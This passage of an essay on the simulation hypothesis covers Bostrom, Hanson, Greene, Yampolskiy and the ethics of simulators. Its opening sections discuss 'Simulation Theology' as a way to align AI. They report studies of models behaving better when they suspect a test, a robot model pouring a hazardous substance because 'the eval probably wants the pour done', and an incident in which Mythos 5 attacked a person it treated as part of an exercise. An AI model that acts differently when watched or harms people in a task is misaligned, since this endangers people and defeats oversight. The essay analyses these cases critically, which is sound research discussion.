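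Habdank reports no experiments of his own and relies on findings that models behave better when they believe someone is testing them. In one study he cites, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. In another, awareness of being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions. AISI's results for the newest Anthropic models would also fit this pattern.

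*SayDo* (2026) tested AI models that control robots and found that, across all the models, suspecting a test had no systematic effect on the outcome. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did act unsafely less often when it suspected a test, in 24% of those hazardous tasks compared with 39% of the others. In one episode, a model recognised that it was in a simulated test and considered that the correct response might be to refuse to pour a substance. It then reasoned, "But the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured the substance.

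Habdank proposes an experiment to separate the possible causes. Developers would train copies of one model on different material: the full worldview, an all-seeing observer alone, a threat of shutdown alone, an equally elaborate story with no bearing on behaviour, or the worldview's rules without the story. He says developers should use the plain rules if they work as well as the full worldview.

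### Does the July incident count against the idea?

The incident doesn't refute Simulation Theology, because Mythos 5 hadn't adopted anything like it. Mythos 5 treated one person as a prop in an exercise, as if there were nobody to hurt. In Simulation Theology, everyone is simulated and human lives are the simulation's whole purpose, so the fact that someone is simulated doesn't excuse harming them.

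This is a bigger problem for anthropic capture, which relies on an AI to guess sensibly what its simulators would reward. An AI that tries to please unseen simulators may assume they want whatever it was already doing. Mythos 5 argued that the designers of its exercise must have provided a way to win, that the other routes were closed, and that the designers must therefore have put this person there for it to attack. The robot model guessed that its testers wanted the pour.

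Habdank foresees this, and includes a rule that no AI may claim to know what the simulator wants beyond the general aim. The rule is good, but an AI has to keep following it throughout a long task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its exercise immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A principle learned in training might last longer than a reminder, and Habdank's experiment could test this.

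The incident also challenges the formula's assumption that an AI acts on its credence. In replays, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic showed it stronger evidence that it was on the real internet. The share of replays in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Training an AI to give Simulation Theology a higher credence might likewise change what it says without changing its behaviour. Habdank would not count such an AI as having adopted the worldview, since he requires its measured credence to predict its choices.

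When Anthropic inserted one line of text stating that the server was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued by the same route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. An AI that had learned to regard the whole universe as simulated would need to understand that line the same way. It would have to distinguish a mock-up, where there may be nobody to hurt, from a simulated universe full of people who can suffer.

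## Should people who may be simulated act differently, or try to leave?

People who suspect they are simulated have to decide how to treat their neighbours, as Mythos 5 did. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) advises them to care less about others, live more for today, be entertaining, and keep any famous people around them happy. Bostrom recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to people and animals, which is also good advice if the world isn't simulated.

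### Living for an audience

Hanson starts from a standard decision rule. You should consider what an action would achieve in each world you might live in, and weight each result by your credence that you live there. If an action has different consequences in a simulation, even a small credence that you are simulated should have some influence on your decision.

To work out those consequences, he has to guess what simulations are for, and he assumes our descendants will make them for roughly the same reasons people do today. Some will be for research, but perhaps the vast majority will be for entertainment. He imagines someone in the future who wants to spend an evening as a film star at a party at the turn of the millennium. The program simulates only the building and the people inside it. If the visitor goes for a walk, it may delete the guests and create people in the street instead. A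 simulated guest who knew all this would try to keep the visitor amused and indoors. She wouldn't save for retirement or send money to the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation won't last until she retires and doesn't include Ethiopia.

Nobody knows anything so specific about our own world. Hanson's advice therefore works only if the simulations we might be in give us, on average, reason to change our decisions in the same direction, and he thinks they do. He argues that we should discount the future because many simulations probably end early. He also says we should worry less about distant people, because they may be crude programs, like film extras mumbling "peas and carrots". And he suggests trying to take part in pivotal events, since simulators probably prefer them.

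Even if Hanson is right about the direction of the effect, it can be small. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that you are simulated, and any simulation has a 1% chance of ending each year. If you are simulated, there is a 74% chance that your world will still exist in 30 years. A pension due then is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.74, or about 95% of what it would be worth if you were certain you were not simulated, so you have reason to save almost as much as before. Bostrom likewise judges that Hanson's points may be sound as far as they go but are quite weak, and that other considerations partly cancel them.

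Some of the items on Hanson's own list cancel each other out. An audience that likes drama might reward you for being violent or outrageous, while simulators who like to play a moral god would punish you for it. Caring less about others is also riskier than spending your pension. If there is a 5% chance that a stranger feels nothing, her pain should still count for 95% of what it would if you were certain she felt it.

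The programmer Hal Finney quickly complained that the advice depended too much on what the simulators want, and counted 21 "ifs" in it (quoted in a mailing-list message, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson 2001). Mark Walker, whom Hanson quoted two days later, pointed out that if the experimenters want to study people who don't know they are simulated, we ought to behave as if we weren't simulated.

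Bostrom assumes much less about the simulators. Whatever they wanted, they produced a world with regularities that we can study, so ordinary science remains our best guide to how they set it up. He thinks the simulation hypothesis should change most of our beliefs only slightly, because we have so little idea how posthumans think. He has to assume that the regularities will continue. Simulators who planned to stop the program next week might have given us the same evidence as simulators who planned to run it for a million years. But if we can't tell which they plan to do, the possibility gives us no particular reason to change our own plans.

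### What would we gain by leaving?

Yampolskiy lists many reasons to want to escape. People in base reality probably know the answers to questions we can only argue about, such as who made our world and why. They have more computing power than we do. Someone who escaped might avoid dying when the simulators shut our world down, and might even become immortal. He also argues that if the simulation is an experiment on conscious beings, it is unethical, and its subjects should be able to withdraw.

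The first three reasons are weaker than they look. We could learn where we came from through a message from the simulators, without leaving. The extra computing power would belong to somebody else, and a newly arrived program would depend on its hosts for a machine to run on. Those hosts could switch it off, so leaving would make us safer only if they were kinder or more careful than the previous ones.

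Refusing to be an experimental subject is a different reason to leave, because it doesn't depend on the outside being better. A volunteer in a drug trial can walk out without showing that she'll be happier at home. We never volunteered, so our claim to withdraw is at least as good as hers. But a right to leave doesn't include a right to endanger everyone who stays. It also doesn't justify the "retribution" that Yampolskiy says subjects might seek, since many people outside may have had nothing to do with the experiment.

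Yampolskiy also suggests that anyone who wants to do good should work on the real world instead of the simulated one. If Chalmers is right that a simulated world is real, this is a false contrast. Yampolskiy himself says that our suffering is real even if we are simulated, so relieving it here is worthwhile.

### Is contact with base reality valuable in itself?

Someone might want to reach base reality even if it offered nothing beyond being real. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for such a desire in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse to plug in, even if the machine guaranteed a lifetime of pleasure.

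He suggested three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine would limit us to a reality that people had made, with no real contact with anything deeper.

The first two reasons hardly apply to an ancestor simulation. If a simulated child is conscious, a simulated doctor who sets her broken leg has really relieved her pain, and may have needed real courage to reach her. Only the third reason would give a simulated person something to regret.

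Suppose two women have lives that are exactly alike, except that one lives in base reality and the other in an ancestor simulation. If contact with base reality is valuable in itself, the first woman's life is better, although neither will ever notice the difference. That isn't absurd, since most of us would rather have a faithful spouse than one whose affairs we never discovered. But the simulated woman's husband may be faithful. She is wrong about what matter is ultimately made of, and most people have been wrong about that without their lives seeming much worse.

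Entering Nozick's experience machine would also mean giving up your family and work, whereas a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation would have to give up hers to leave. Some of our reluctance to enter the machine may come from not wanting to abandon the life we have, which would be a reason for her to stay. Contact with base reality may be valuable in itself, but it is hard to believe that it matters more than staying with her children.

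### What might make the simulators stop?

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene argues that even looking for evidence that we are simulated could be fatal. He expects many simulators to be researchers who want to know how history would have gone if something had been different. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, they would have to run many simulations with varied starting conditions and look for trends. If the people in one simulation proved that they were simulated, and the discovery changed the course of events, that simulation would no longer show what would have happened in an unsimulated world, and the researchers might end it.

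Greene compares testing the simulation hypothesis to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If nothing happens, you have learned little, just as physicists learn little from a search that finds no flaw. If the gun fires, you die and can't use the answer. Greene adds that physicists would not have been allowed to take such a risk with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If they had found even a 0.001% chance that it would destroy the world, only extreme expected rewards would have justified continuing.

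Philosophical argument about simulations doesn't carry this risk, because unsimulated people would argue about them too. Hanson even suggests that it could be a problem if too few of us argued about them.

Greene thinks building our own simulations would also be dangerous. His example is Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that can simulate her past life millions of times. To stop the simulations from nesting without limit, the program deletes any simulated Margaret who decides to run it herself. To work out whether Margaret should run the program, Greene gives running it a value of 1 if she is in base reality and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it a value of 0.

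Margaret expects her simulated selves to reason as she does. If she decides to run a million simulations, that decision is evidence that the original Margaret did the same, in which case she herself is almost certainly one of the million. The expected value of running the program is then close to −1, so by this way of reasoning, called *evidential decision theory*, she should not run it.

Under *causal decision theory*, only the effects of Margaret's choice matter, and her choice can't change whether she is already simulated. By Greene's values, she should run the program if she thinks the chance that it would delete her is below one half. But the surer she becomes that she will run it, the more likely it is that she is simulated and that running it will delete her. If she then decides not to run it, deletion seems less likely, and running it looks attractive again. Some causal theorists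 think she can't reach a stable decision. Greene concludes that people in our position should not create ancestor simulations, and should take this as a reason to believe that we are in base reality.

Discovery and nesting are only two of the possible causes. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, list ten, from what they consider the most probable to the least. We could knowingly do something about only a few of them:

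| Why the simulation ends | Could we prevent it? |
|---|---|
| It overloads the simulators' computers | Perhaps, by limiting our own computing |
| The simulators wanted to see the first superintelligent AI, and it has arrived | Perhaps, by delaying it |
| The simulators are modelling a global catastrophe | Perhaps, by avoiding the catastrophe |
| Errors or viruses build up | No |
| We find undeniable proof that we are simulated | Yes, by not looking |
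| The simulators have the answer they wanted | No, because we don't know the question |
| An accident, such as a power cut | No |
| The simulators are simulated, and somebody ends their world | No |
| Everyone inside has died, or every process has stopped | Only by surviving |
| We cross some threshold that we don't know about | Not knowingly |

Turchin and colleagues rank overload first, based on judgement rather than calculation. They mention the Bitcoin network, which by their estimate performed about 10²³ operations a second in 2019. A year at that rate comes to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, or 0.3% of Bostrom's lowest published estimate for simulating humanity's mental history. Simulators with enough computing power for all those brains would barely notice the addition, unless tracking the machines took far more computation than the machines themselves perform.

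A posthuman civilisation would take much more computing power to simulate. Bostrom says that simulating even one might take too much, in which case we should expect the simulators to stop our world when we are about to become posthuman. If the first of his three propositions is true, we will almost certainly never become posthuman. If the third is true and the simulators avoid using that much computing power, they will stop us before we do. In a message to the mailing list, Bostrom (2001) therefore hoped for the second, that hardly any posthumans run ancestor simulations. He has since added, in his FAQ, that ending a simulated civilisation wouldn't necessarily mean ending the people in it.

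### Opposite guesses about the same simulators

Each of these warnings assumes something about what the simulators want. Robert Bradbury, who supplied Bostrom's figure for a planet-sized computer, thought they might want to see how civilisations cope with the arrival of superintelligence. According to the exchange that Hanson preserves, Bradbury saw this as a reason to keep a simulation running through the stage at which Bostrom expects it to stop.

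Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, reply to Greene in a similar way. The simulators may suspect that they are simulated themselves. If so, they might be especially interested in what happens when people discover they are in a simulation, and might even end the simulations in which nobody seems likely to discover it. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also doubt that the discovery would disrupt history much, since we would still have wars, pandemics and a warming climate to deal with, and religious people already believe that somebody made the world.

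A small calculation shows how much depends on the purpose. Suppose a test would certainly reveal a simulation. Life continuing as usual has a value of 0, finding out that we are simulated is worth 1, and a shutdown costs 1,000. Historians have a 10% chance of shutting us down if we find out. Simulators who want to watch the discovery have a 10% chance of shutting us down if we never try. A third group of simulators isn't watching at all. The expected values, if we are simulated, are:

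| The simulators | We test | We don't test |
|---|---|---|
| Historians, who want us unaware | −99.1 | 0 |
| Researchers waiting for the discovery | 1 | −100 |
| Nobody is watching | 1 | 0 |

If you give these purposes probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, testing has an expected value of about −59 and not testing −10, so it is better not to test. If you swap the first two probabilities, testing comes to about −9 and not testing to −60, so it is better to test as soon as possible. If the first two are both 35%, the values are about −34 and −35, so close that the choice can depend on how curious you are.

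Your credence in being simulated doesn't affect whether testing is the better choice, as long as testing uses no resources and makes no difference in base reality. Compared with certainty, a credence of 0.2 divides every expected value by five, so the better choice stays the same.

Greene would reject the even split. He denies that his argument is a version of Pascal's Wager, in which an infinite reward for believing in God is supposed to outweigh any finite loss. The losses in his argument are finite, and he bases his probabilities on how people use simulations now. But Hanson uses the same method and concludes that most simulations are for fun, whereas Greene concludes that research is at least as likely. If the method can't settle that, we can hardly use it to judge whether a particular group of researchers would want us to find out that we are simulated. Greene admits an exception for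 simulations designed to study that discovery.

Trying to escape involves the same uncertainty and usually interferes with the program more conspicuously. Bostrom compares it to banging two rocks together in the hope of causing a nuclear explosion, which is foolish because it can't work and would be more foolish if it could. That is a fair warning to anyone acting alone, since a failed attempt could kill billions of people who had no say in it. The warning would be less persuasive if we had good evidence that the simulators were about to stop the program anyway, because we would then have little to lose, but we have no such evidence now.

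### What would the keepers owe us?

People who run a simulation know what it is for, so they have less excuse than its inhabitants for getting the ethics wrong. We may be running simulations with inhabitants before we learn whether we are in one. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. He counts systems with outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals and a personality, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Simulated people account for much of his expected total, mainly because there is a small chance of enormous numbers of them. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, writes partly for well-meaning people who may have to decide whether to build large social simulations.

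In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Moravec doubts that running a painful simulation is necessarily more wicked than writing a sad novel. He thinks the suffering already exists in an abstract mathematical world, and the author merely looks on. But this reasoning would also excuse an ordinary torturer, who could claim to be looking on too, since every possible torture would already exist in the same way. If running the program causes the suffering, as Bostrom's argument assumes, whoever starts it is responsible.

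Keepers would therefore need a good reason to create people whose lives contain serious suffering. Greene mentions a proposal to use simulations to study criminal sentencing, and asks us to imagine an advanced version with jails. Conscious prisoners would serve every year of their sentences so that somebody outside could compare the results. Better statistics would be a poor justification, particularly if the keepers could get them from a program without conscious people.

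Turchin and colleagues suggest that kind simulators could switch off a person's experience whenever her pain became too intense, and leave her with a false memory of it. Nobody knows whether a person could go on behaving normally without experience. Bostrom considers a more extreme version, in which nobody ever suffers and all memories of suffering are false. He remarks that you can take this seriously only when you aren't suffering. Anyone in agony now knows that the simulators have not spared her this pain. Turchin and colleagues also conclude that if benevolent simulators refuse to create worlds like ours, the ones who do create them are probably indifferent or worse.

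Yampolskiy says we should give simulated people a way to avoid suffering and a built-in exit. He also thinks there might be a duty to rescue people from other simulations, as some believe there is to rescue animals from factory farms. An exit is useful only to people who know about it, and telling them could ruin a simulation run to study history. Psychologists who deceive volunteers face a milder form of this problem, and they usually explain the deception afterwards. Whoever runs the simulation could do the same at the end of each simulated life and let the person choose what happens next. The person still wouldn't have consented to being simulated, but this would be much better than deleting her.

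The simulators couldn't easily claim that letting people live on after a simulation ends would take too much computing power. By Bostrom's highest estimate, running the brains of eight billion people at ordinary speed takes about 8 × 10²⁶ operations a second, which is less than a quadrillionth of what a planet-sized computer can do. After a trillion simulations of that size, keeping everyone's mind running would take less than a thousandth of one such computer. Simulating their surroundings would take more, as would granting any wish to become posthuman. But simulators with enough computing power to make Bostrom's third proposition likely could let most of us live on in some modest world.

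Keepers might also have a selfish reason to behave well. Bostrom points out that if nobody can be sure of being in base reality, everybody has to consider that they may be simulated by someone who will reward or punish them. Even the people in base reality would then have a reason to act ethically, and knowing this would strengthen everyone else's reason. This works only if the simulators reward kindness. They might prefer to be entertained, as Hanson fears, and a keeper who was decent only in the hope of a reward could then decide to entertain them at the expense of the people he simulates.
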